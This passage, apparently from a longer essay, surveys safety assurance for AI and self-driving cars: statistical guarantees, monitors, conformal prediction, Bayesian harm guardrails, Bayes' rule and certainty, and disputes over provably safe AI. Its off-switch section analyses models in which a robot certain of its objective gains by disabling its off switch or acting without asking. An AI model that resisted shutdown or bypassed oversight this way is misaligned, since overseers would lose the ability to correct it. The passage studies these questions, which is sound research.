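Bloomfield and Rushby extend this reasoning to a general policy for AI, which they call the dependability perspective. Safety engineers can try to avoid faults, tolerate them, or recover from the failures they cause. Avoiding faults to a high standard requires a thorough understanding of how a component works. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is currently infeasible for machine learning, where developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment, and they call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They would therefore guard the AI with simpler systems, as the Simplex architecture does.

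Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with a trustworthiness perspective, in which assurance would come from the AI itself, through careful training, internal guardrails and examination. Self-driving cars need some of both, since their guards usually rely on learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers of protection, with simpler or different systems guarding the first guard and conventional engineering as the last layer. They also recommend using varied methods of perception and defining operating conditions narrowly.

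How much assurance a system needs depends on the harm it could cause. As a rough scale, they call a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 weak assurance, 1 in a million modest and 1 in a billion strong. For risks to humanity's existence, they suggest 1 in a trillion. Irreversible harms allow no recovery, so the methods they recommend for ordinary AI products become less useful as the stakes rise.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, explain why a learned component can't play the part of channel B. Conventional software can be possibly perfect because someone has specified what it should do. Learned perception has no such specification, and failures of trained networks are so easy to find that a perfect one seems unlikely. Formal verification of networks was also limited to about 10,000 neurons when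 they wrote. They conclude that engineers should aim for statistical guarantees of the form

P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here err is the probability that the component makes a mistake on an input drawn from its normal use, ε is the highest acceptable value of err, and δ is the chance that the testers have drawn the wrong conclusion from their data. The 3/p rule gives a guarantee of this kind, with about 3,000 correct answers in a row giving ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than a guarantee that failures never happen, but they consider the stronger guarantee infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain.

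Bensalem and colleagues don't expect a useful guarantee for a network alone, so they propose adding a monitor. It records the network's internal activity on known examples and groups similar ones into boxes, some where the network was right and others where it was wrong. The monitor accepts the network's answer if a new input falls into a box of correct answers and rejects it if the input falls into a box of mistakes. If testers try 300 fresh examples in a box and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate there is below 1%. The examples must be fresh because the old ones determined where the box was. Engineers must also estimate how often an input will fall into any box, and Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two estimates to future work. Their argument does not rule out proofs about a whole system, such as the braking theorem.

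### Conformal prediction

A statistical guarantee can also specify how much to distrust each output. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, adds a margin of error to the predictions of any model, however the model works. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. In the simplest version, the engineers do the following:

1. They set aside n examples with known distances, none of which they used in training.
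2. They give each example a score, the estimated distance minus the true one, so a high score is a dangerous overestimate.
3. They choose an acceptable miss rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, is the margin q.
4. In use, they subtract q from each new estimate and treat the result as a lower bound on the true distance.

With 999 examples and a miss rate of 1%, q is the 990th score. If that score is 1.5 metres, the car treats an estimate of 60 metres as 58.5. The true distance is then at least the lowered estimate with a probability of at least 99%. This holds for any network, although a poor one will need a larger margin.

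The proof depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the 999 old examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent examples from an unchanging source are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990.

This gives the braking controller a bound on sensor error, but the guarantee is much weaker than the one the theorem assumes. It allows one reading in a hundred to be wrong by more than the margin, and a car takes many readings a second. Reducing the miss rate to one in a billion would take about a billion examples, because with fewer, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list. The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If 5% of driving takes place in fog, a bound that always holds in clear air but only 80% of the time in fog still meets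 the 99% target.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee. If the engineers collected their examples in summer and the car now drives through November fog, the new scores will tend to be higher than the old ones, and the bound will fail more than 1% of the time. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published a correction that gives more weight to the old examples that resemble the new conditions. It requires knowing how much more common each kind of input has become, and it assumes that the distribution of true distances for a given input hasn't changed.

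Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a repair in 2021 that needs neither condition. Their method adjusts the working miss rate after every prediction:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the bound failed and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. With a target of 1% and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.00495, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.00005. Ninety-nine successes therefore cancel one miss, and the long-run miss rate approaches 1% however the conditions change. But the method requires the true distance after each prediction, and the misses may all occur close together, for example on the first foggy morning.

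### Bounding harm without knowing the true theory

Conformal prediction limits errors in predictions, but a cautious system also needs to know whether an action might cause harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a learner that considers many theories of how the world works and never becomes certain of any. They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging the members' estimates of the risk of harm could hide a minority's correct warning. Always using the highest estimate would never understate the risk, but it would rule out almost any action. They instead take the highest estimate among the members whose theories are still plausible.

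To decide which theories are plausible, the learner ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the miss rate in conformal prediction.) Let P(true) be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δ × P(true), then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action considered,

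true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

The proof uses a supermartingale, like the certificates in Giacobbe and colleagues' work. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior never rises on average, so the probability that the posterior ever falls below δ × P(true) is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it is greater than α, and the learner keeps the true theory. The highest estimate among the theories kept is then at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

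For example, if the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005, such as 0.0004. Say three theories have posteriors of 0.9, 0.0995 and 0.0005, and they put the probability that an action causes harm at 0.1%, 1% and 60%. The average, weighted by the posteriors, is only 0.22%, but the learner has to keep all three theories, so its bound is 60% and it would refuse the action. Bengio and colleagues' result doesn't require independent observations, and the data may depend on the learner's earlier actions. It does require the true theory to have a prior above zero, because otherwise no amount of data would bring that theory into consideration.

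One experiment tested the idea on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Ten hidden binary digits determine the average rewards, so there are 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at first. The agent wants high rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns, a guardrail with a very small α rejected nearly every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were common. Intermediate values performed much like a guardrail that used the average estimate.

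The theorem offers little help in choosing an intermediate value. Each theory has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000, and any α above roughly 1 in 1,000 carries no guarantee. The experiment also included a guardrail that used the true theory. When it permitted actions with up to a 10% chance of an explosion, the agent often died. Taking 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of an explosion gives a 93% chance of at least one. The limit on each action must therefore be much stricter than the acceptable risk for the whole task.

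Bengio and colleagues list larger problems that remain before anyone could use such a guardrail on a powerful AI: the amount of computation needed to calculate the posteriors, the difficulty of defining harm, and the danger that an agent will learn to exploit errors in a neural network's estimate of the risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and co-authors, develops the wider plan. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would generate theories and answer questions about them with explicit uncertainty, without pursuing goals of its own, and could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. The paper sets out a research programme and does not solve the problem of excessive caution.

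### Who can check the priors?

Critics can fairly object that these methods replace an unattainable certainty with numbers nobody can verify. The 95% confidence that a system has no faults is a judgement. In principle, someone could check such judgements by following a hundred systems given the same figure and seeing whether about five are faulty. But few systems are similar enough to compare, and a fault that causes one failure in ten million hours may never show up. The other methods depend on similar assumptions: that two channels share no unsuspected flaw, that future roads resemble those in the calibration data, or that the true theory is among those considered.

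The objection matters little where failures are common enough to count. Two engineers with very different priors about Waymo's injury rate would now largely agree, because the data outweigh their priors. If the claim were one failure in a billion hours, their priors would still determine the answer, and both engineers would have to defend them by explaining how the system works. Aircraft engineers can usually explain flight software this way, but nobody can yet do so for a large neural network. If a car relies on one, support for that claim has to come mainly from the simpler parts around the network.

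## Does Bayes' rule show that certainty prevents learning?

Lee's argument from Bayes' rule applies only to claims assigned a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A car has to learn about roads, weather and other drivers, so it matters whether the claims it treats as certain are about those things or something else, such as its own braking program.

### Why 0 and 1 stay where they are

Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so a claim with a probability of 0 stays at 0, and a claim with a probability of 1 stays at 1 because its negation stays at 0. This holds only if P(E), the probability of the evidence, is above zero. Someone who is certain that a road is dry gives a probability of 0 to anything that could never happen on a dry road. If it happens anyway, Bayes' rule requires dividing 0 by 0, so the new probability is undefined. The rule therefore doesn't oblige anyone to keep believing that the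 road is dry after evidence that contradicts it.

Odds make it easier to compare 0 with a very small number. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a probability of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim. Odds of 0 stay at 0 whatever ratio multiplies them. A probability of 1 corresponds to infinite odds, which stay infinite when multiplied by any ratio above zero.

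Suppose a claim has a prior probability of one in a trillion, and each of a series of independent observations is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

| Observations | Prior of one in a trillion | Prior of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in a billion | 0 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 0 |
| 30 | about 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| 40 | 52% | 0 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 0 |

The two people would behave almost identically for the first 30 observations. After 50, one would be nearly convinced and the other's belief would not have changed.

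### A car that is certain and still learns

A system that is certain of a claim S can't learn about S or about whatever S logically settles, but it can still learn about everything else. For example, engineers might prove from the braking controller's code that the controller never passes on a proposed acceleration while, by its own figures, the car is closer than the minimal safe distance. The car's software could then treat this invariant, S, as certain.

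It is uncertain how slippery the road is. Suppose the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared on a dry road, 3.5 on a wet road and 2 on an icy road, and that the prior probabilities of these conditions are 90%, 8% and 2%. When the car brakes gently, a wheel slips 1% of the time on a dry road, 10% on a wet one and 60% on an icy one. If a wheel slips, the new probability of each condition is its prior multiplied by the probability of a slip in that condition, scaled so that the three results sum to 1.

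| Claim | Before | After one slip | After two slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road is dry | 90% | 31% | 1% |
| The road is wet | 8% | 28% | 10% |
| The road is icy | 2% | 41% | 89% |
| S | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After two slips, the car should plan for ice. At 20 metres per second, this more than doubles the distance that its controller requires before letting it accelerate. S doesn't affect the Bayesian update, because a wheel is equally likely to slip whether or not the program is correct. But S makes the new estimate useful, because the controller acts on whatever braking strength the software supplies.

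Certainty about a false claim does more damage, because it affects what the car learns about other things. Suppose that the road is icy 2% of the time, that the wheel sensor is faulty 0.1% of the time, and that otherwise the road is dry and the sensor works. Ice and a faulty sensor each produce a slip reading 60% of the time, and a dry road does so 1% of the time. After three slip readings in a row, the car should be 95% confident of ice. If the road was icy but the car's designers had set the probability of ice to 0, the car would still learn from the same readings, but it would become 99.5% confident of something false, that the sensor was faulty.

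### What a proof makes certain

The theorem about the braking controller has the form

P(safe | assumptions) = 1

Overall confidence also depends on whether the assumptions hold:

P(safe) = P(assumptions) + P(safe | assumptions fail) × P(assumptions fail)

Suppose only the brakes are in doubt. An engineer is 99% confident that the brakes deliver the strength B that the proof assumes, and thinks a car with weaker brakes would still complete a trip safely 90% of the time. The engineer's probability of a safe trip is then 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 99.9%.

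The engineer now runs a brake test that sound brakes pass 99.9% of the time and weak ones 20% of the time. If the car passes, confidence in the brakes rises to 99.8%, and the risk on a trip falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000. If it fails, confidence drops to 11% and the risk rises to about 1 in 11. Either result changes the engineer's opinion of the car a great deal, while the theorem's probability stays at 1.

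Being certain of the theorem even helps the engineer learn from a crash. If a crash is impossible when the assumptions hold, one crash shows that an assumption failed. But Lee's algebra does apply to an engineer who gives a bug in the theorem prover no chance at all, because that engineer could never conclude that the prover was at fault. With a one-in-a-million chance, the engineer would still suspect the brakes and sensors first, but would turn to the prover if they all turned out to be working.

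### The advice to avoid 0 and 1

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, because in 1650 Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". In Lindley's example, you should give the claim that the moon is made of green cheese at least a small probability, such as one in a million, because otherwise you wouldn't change your mind even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese. Philosophers discuss a related principle called regularity, which Hájek defines in *Staying Regular?* as the rule that if X is possible, its probability is above zero.

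Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, goes further in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. He would like a probability theory without absolute certainty, even about logic. His main argument measures probability as the logarithm of the odds, in decibels, because evidence then adds instead of multiplying. Moving from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes 10 decibels of evidence, as much as moving from 0.5 to 0.91. Moving from 0.502 to 0.503 takes only about 0.02. On this scale 0 and 1 are infinitely far away, so reaching them would take infinitely strong evidence.

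An observation can be infinitely strong evidence for a claim if it could not have happened unless the claim were true. But anyone who treats an observation that way is already certain that it was impossible otherwise. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that a reasoner who starts without certainties about the world won't acquire any by conditioning on ordinary evidence. It does not show that 0 and 1 have no place in the mathematics. Standard probability theory requires the probabilities of all the possibilities to sum to 1, and it assigns probability 0 to a coin landing both heads and tails on one toss. Yudkowsky acknowledges that theorists would need to rederive some results without assuming that sum.

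As advice about the physical world, the rule is not very restrictive. In *Absolute Authority*, Yudkowsky points out that 99.9999% confidence is already an extraordinary claim, since it means you could make a million equally strong independent statements and be wrong about once.

### When there are infinitely many possibilities

The advice is easy to follow with a finite list of possibilities, but impossible to follow for a spinning pointer that can stop at any exact angle. At most ten angles can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a thousand can have 1/1,000 or more, and so on. All the angles with a positive probability would therefore fit in one endless list, but a circle has more angles than even an endless list can hold. So almost every exact angle must have a probability of 0, even though the pointer has to stop at one of them.

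A prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely can mislead engineers who assess reliability. It assigns probability 0 to a failure rate of exactly 0, and no amount of failure-free operation can raise that probability. With this prior, testing can only increase confidence that the rate is low. Anyone who wants to learn that a system is perfect has to give perfection a positive probability at the start, as Bloomfield and Rushby do.

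Some defenders of regularity use infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction. Timothy Williamson (2007) argued in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* that these do not help. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin every second for ever, and let p be the probability that every toss lands heads. The first toss must land heads, which has a probability of 1/2, and so must all the others. But the tosses from the second onwards form an endless series just like the original, so the probability that they all land heads should also be p. That gives p = p/2, and the only solution, infinitesimal or not, is 0. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, disputes the inference that the two series have the same probability of landing all heads because they have the same structure.

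A similar problem arises with the pointer. From a starting point on the circle, we can mark an endless series of points in equal steps, with a step length that never lands on the same point twice. Turning the whole pattern by one step moves each mark to where the next one was and leaves only the starting point empty. If turning the pattern does not change its probability, the starting point must have a probability of 0. Someone who insists on a positive probability has to accept that turning a pattern can change its probability.

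Kenny Easwaran argued in 2014 that it is a mistake to expect probabilities to represent every distinction. A probability function also comes with a set of possibilities, and that set already shows whether an outcome with probability 0 is possible. He also thinks infinitesimals are too fine-grained to represent anyone's actual degrees of belief. *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* (2022) keeps a weaker, non-numerical principle that nobody should be at least as confident of something impossible as of something possible.

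This causes little difficulty for a car, because its digital sensors have finitely many readings and its engineers ask about ranges of speed and distance, all of which can have positive probabilities. But when there are infinitely many possibilities, someone can give a claim a probability of 1 and still treat its opposite as possible, so a probability of 1 may fall short of what people ordinarily mean by certainty.

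### Whether learning needs certainties

The advice to avoid assigning a probability of 1 conflicts with conditioning. When a person conditions on E, the new probability of E is P(E | E), which is 1, so someone who never gave any claim about the world a probability of 1 could never learn by conditioning.

Richard Jeffrey, who held that probabilities go "all the way down", proposed a more general rule for uncertain evidence. If an experience changes the probability of E to q without making it certain, then

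new P(H) = P(H | E) × q + P(H | not E) × (1 − q)

Suppose a car's camera records a road sign in fog, and its software assigns a probability q of 70% to E, the claim that the sign warns of ice. If the road is icy 40% of the time where there is such a sign and 1% of the time elsewhere, the new probability of ice is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3, or about 28%. Conditioning is the special case in which q is 1. The rule assumes that the foggy image doesn't change how reliable the signs are, and it doesn't determine q. It also never changes a probability of 0 or 1, because a claim with either probability keeps it whether or not E is true.

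A system can also condition on a claim that is much harder to doubt. If a car conditions on "the camera reported a pedestrian" rather than "there is a pedestrian", it can still conclude later that the report was wrong.

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that if anything is to be probable, something must be certain. Suppose a claim is 99% probable given some evidence, that evidence is 99% probable given further evidence, and so on. Multiplying the figures gives 37% after a hundred steps, and the product approaches zero as the chain grows. Lewis concluded that the chain has to end in something certain, and he proposed that it ends in reports of immediate experience, such as how something looks to the person seeing it.

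Hans Reichenbach replied that such reports can be wrong too, and that the multiplication leaves out the chance that a claim is true even if the evidence for it is false. Suppose each claim in the chain is 99% probable if the next one is true and 4% probable if it isn't. If the next claim has a probability of 80%, so does this one, because 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the probability starts at some other value, each link removes 5% of its distance from 80%. After a hundred links, the result is within half a percentage point of 80%, whether the claim at the far end of the chain was certainly true or certainly false.

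So a claim can have a stable probability without depending on anything certain. Lewis could still ask what justifies the 99% and the 4%. The calculation treats these figures as fixed, but using it doesn't require certainty that they are correct. An engineer can estimate them from past records and revise them later.

### Certainty about one's own success

According to a standard theorem, even Bayesians who otherwise avoid probabilities of 1 must assign a probability of 1 to their own opinions converging to the truth on any question that an endless stream of data would settle. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, objects that this makes a kind of arrogance compulsory.

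A learner who watches an endless stream of 0s and 1s and treats it as the tosses of a fair coin gives every exact stream a probability of 0. The claim that the stream eventually becomes all 0s covers infinitely many streams, but these can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so their probabilities still add up to 0. If every digit is in fact 0, the claim is true, but she will always give it a probability of 0. Yet at the start she is certain that her opinion will converge to the truth, because she gives a total probability of 0 to the streams on which it doesn't.

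The theorem assumes countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an endless list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that Bayesians may reject this rule and can then doubt that they will converge. Many statisticians would be reluctant to reject it because their standard theorems rely on it.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, call for more assurance in machine learning. By their definition, a machine has learned the probability of rain only if it meets two conditions. Under the Truth Condition, its estimates must converge to the true probability. Under the Assurance Condition, it must also prove that they will, using only mathematics and its record of observations, without assuming that future days will resemble past ones. Kim and Kang require a probability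 of exactly 1 for this assurance because a proof either exists or does not. In their view, a machine that converges without such a proof is a lucky guesser, because it has to allow infinitely many times that its estimate may be wrong.

This is almost the reverse of Lee's position, but the two are compatible. The Assurance Condition makes the machine certain that its method will succeed in the long run, while its estimate of the chance of rain can still change every day.

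However, the condition is very hard to meet. A finite weather record is compatible with any future, so convergence normally can't be proved without an assumption about how the weather behaves. Kim and Kang show that both conditions hold in one case, the probability of a sentence in a finite, idealized body of text. By their standard, the car that inferred ice from two slips hasn't learned anything about ice. They can define learning this way, but a car can brake earlier based on an estimate without proving that the estimate will converge. A system that allows for the possibility of error also hasn't necessarily made one.

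### Certainty that people can revise

In *Absolute Authority*, Yudkowsky infers that if you could change your mind about a claim, you did not give it a probability of exactly 1. The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected that inference. He held that people fully believe many things, meaning that they give them a probability of 1 and see no serious possibility of being wrong, but that they can still have good reasons to stop believing them later.

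Levi can say this because he did not think conditioning was the only rational way to change a belief. Conditioning adds information, but a person can also give up a full belief. Its probability then falls below 1, to whatever the person would have assigned it without already fully believing it. Levi thought giving up a full belief needed a special reason, such as an observation that contradicts what the person already believes, which conditioning cannot handle, or a wish to give a rival theory a fair hearing.

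In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the best-known formal theory of such changes, belief revision theory. When a new claim contradicts old beliefs, the reasoner removes as few of them as possible, starting with the least entrenched, and then adds the claim and its consequences. Suppose a car's software fully believes that the road is dry, the brakes are sound, and sound brakes deliver 5 metres per second squared on a dry road. Under full braking, the car slows at only 2. The software has to drop one of the three beliefs, and its designers would probably have made "the road is dry" the easiest to give up.

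Fulton and Platzer's model monitor does something similar when a car's movement doesn't match the verified equations. In the Cruise recall, by contrast, engineers had to make the revisions.

Levi's account therefore weakens the claim that certainty prevents learning, since a system can treat something as certain and still have a procedure for giving it up. But until it does, certainty has its usual effects. A car that is certain the road is dry gives no weight to any harm that ice could cause, however severe. If engineers have to correct this belief after an accident, the correction comes too late to prevent that accident.

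### How a proof can be news

Probability theory seems to rule out learning from a proof. Its axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal Bayesian is already certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet. Such a reasoner would learn nothing from the proof of the braking controller. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that a realistic theory should let people treat a claim as possible until they have worked out that it isn't. Daniel Garber's more formal answer, from 1983, treats a statement such as "these assumptions imply that the car is safe" as a simple claim that a person can be unsure of, even though it is a matter of logic. Suppose an engineer is 60% confident that the implication holds. If it does, the car is certainly safe under the assumptions, and if it doesn't, the engineer still thinks the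 car would be safe 95% of the time. The engineer's confidence in safety, given the assumptions, is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 98%. When a colleague proves the implication, that confidence rises to 100%.

Garber's approach shows how a proof can change someone's beliefs, but not how confident to be before it arrives. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published an algorithm that assigns this confidence, called a logical inductor. It prices mathematical statements as if they were shares that pay one unit if true. No trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. If the algorithm kept the price of a provable statement at 0.6, a trader could keep buying and collecting the payout once the proof appeared, so the price has to approach 1. For statements that the mathematical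 theory can neither prove nor refute, the price settles strictly between 0 and 1.

The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that a reasoner can have sensible, changing degrees of belief about mathematics. Verification is then a form of learning. Engineers start unsure whether a design has a property and become nearly certain when they find a proof.

### A machine that is certain of its objective

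Certainty does the most harm when it concerns what other people are trying to correct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but may not know what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth U to the person, where U may be negative.

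Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 with a probability of 80% and −20 with a probability of 20%. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4, or 4. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the bad action never happens and the expected value is 8. Waiting therefore gains 4. In general, the gain from waiting for a perfectly rational person is the smaller of two amounts:

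- the expected benefit from the cases in which the action is good, here 0.8 × 10 = 8
- the expected harm from the cases in which it is bad, here 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, the expected harm is 0, so waiting gains nothing. The robot also has no reason to bypass the person, as long as the person never makes a mistake. But suppose people press the wrong button 10% of the time. Waiting is then worth 9 to the certain robot, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. The uncertain robot should still wait, because waiting is worth 6.8 and acting is worth 4.

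The two robots would also learn different things from a person who reaches for the switch. The uncertain robot would raise its probability that the action is harmful from 20% to 69%. The certain robot would have to conclude that the person is making a mistake, much as the car that had ruled out ice concluded that its sensor was wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think robots should always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. They also note that a robot may know exactly what a person wants but lack a fact the person has. Certainty about the value of the action itself makes correction worthless, but a delivery robot that is certain only that its owner wants the parcel to arrive intact can still learn from her that a bridge is closed.

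Uncertainty doesn't guarantee that a robot will defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an assistant that deletes files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for version 1.0 is worth 3 on the right system and −1 on the wrong one, while code for version 2.0 is worth 5 on the right system and −5 on the wrong one, where it crashes the computer.

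If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. Under the best joint policy, which is worth 1.75, the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the other code. The assistant does better by sometimes acting on its own, even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her goals. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information made it optimal for the assistant to defer less often.

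*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two other reasons why an uncertain AI might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain that waiting would reveal what people want.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) replaces the robot's given beliefs with ones it learns from examples of a person's choices. If the person sometimes chooses wrongly, the robot will accept supervision only if it is uncertain about her preferences, though uncertainty may not be enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a penalty for communicating. If the robot is certain of the person's preferences, even a small penalty makes it avoid supervision by a person who never errs, because it expects to gain nothing from it.

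They tested the model in 1,000 simulations, in each of which the robot learned the person's preferences from 30 imperfect choices. When the robot kept only a single best estimate of those preferences, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred. It treated the estimate as certain, although an estimate from 30 unreliable choices can easily be wrong. Three methods that tracked the uncertainty led to broadly similar decisions, so a rough measure of uncertainty was much better than none.

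## How far a proof about a model carries over to the world

Everyone in this dispute accepts that a proof applies to a model, not to the world. They disagree about how much the proof is worth once someone has to use it outside the model, and in 2024 two of them bet money on the answer.

### Missing rules and missing data

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that people proposing guaranteed safe AI badly underestimate the gap between symbols and the world. A proof needs a complete set of rules, and he thinks physics, chemistry and biology lack one. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used PropCheck to verify that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proof did not cover a bad transistor in the computer that ran the software. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and an analysis he cites attributes about a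 fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

Biology is harder still. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that DNA synthesizers should not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson replied that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to people is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

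A simulation also requires data on the initial state of the system it models. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 billion terabytes. Even if someone produced a proof about a synthesizer, its buyer would still have to check that the physical machine matched the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden additions.

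Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, made a similar case from the point of view of a software tester. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs, and he likes formal verification. But he sees a serious difficulty in each of the gaps between the property people want, the specification that is supposed to ensure it, the program that implements the specification, and reality. In his view, someone who verifies an AI against a world model still has to show that the world model is accurate. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He said that proving a DNA sequence is harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

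### Designing for a simple model

Omohundro's main reply to Dickson was that engineers can design a system so that a simple model is enough to verify it, rather than having to verify whatever design they are given. A DNA synthesizer, for example, could refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from an approved authority, and erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with it. The proof would then concern the signature check and the tamper detection, and would not require predicting what a virus does. People would still judge which sequences are safe, as committees do now for dangerous laboratory work.

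He also denied that a proof requires a simulation. One of his examples is a weight on a spring, which obeys

m × acceleration = −k × x

where m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. It follows that the total energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², never changes. The first term cannot be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). If k is 200 newtons per metre and E is 1 joule, the weight stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point for ever, and nobody has to know where it is now. The bound even survives a mistake in the model, since friction only removes energy, although a push from outside would break it. The invariant of the braking controller works in much the same way.

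Critics doubted that anything so neat exists for a large neural network interacting with people. Omohundro largely agreed that intelligent behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but said the aim was to prove that it stays within limits.

He was less convincing about physics, where he argued that known laws correctly predict every experiment at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, a range that covers everyday life. Even if that is so, one critic pointed out that nobody can work out from those laws alone how water freezes under pressure. Engineers use measured approximations, each valid within its own range, and a proof about a bridge or a brake would have to use them too.

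Omohundro's case depends most on adversaries. Testing gives a fair estimate of how often a system fails if real use resembles the tests, but an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a program fails on one of the 18 billion billion values that a 64-bit number can take. A billion random tests would almost certainly miss it, while an attacker who can read the code might find it in an afternoon. A proof that covers every input would rule out such a failure. Omohundro therefore thinks that only proof is adequate against powerful AI, and that people who can't put provable bounds on a system's safety shouldn't expose the public to it.

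Attackers can also deliberately break a model's assumptions, as Omohundro's own example shows. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells repeatedly until bits flip in neighbouring cells. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents offers no protection against this. Omohundro would respond by modelling the chip's electrical behaviour as well. A critic raised the same problem with bridges, arguing that the design rules work because engineers apply them in good faith, and that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro accepted that today's engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand such an adversary.

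So he is right that tests are a poor defence against someone who searches for failures, but a proof isn't sufficient either. An attacker facing a proof has to look for a false assumption, which may be much harder to find or may be obvious. He also overreached in claiming, citing Gödel's completeness theorem, that every safe system has a proof of its safety. That theorem covers only statements that hold in every structure satisfying the axioms, and, as Kang and Kim explain, some safe programs have no safety proof in a given theory. His advice to design for verification avoids this problem because it starts from systems that do have a safety proof.

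### A bet on a lock

*Provably Safe AI*, by Goldhaber and Omohundro, listed fourteen projects that could advance the approach, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds liked the lock as a test of the whole disagreement, and it is a good test. A lock is small and its mechanics are well understood, but it has real adversaries, and someone has to define "picking" before proving anything. Commenters soon asked whether using an electronic key that senses the mechanism and adjusts its own shape would count as picking.

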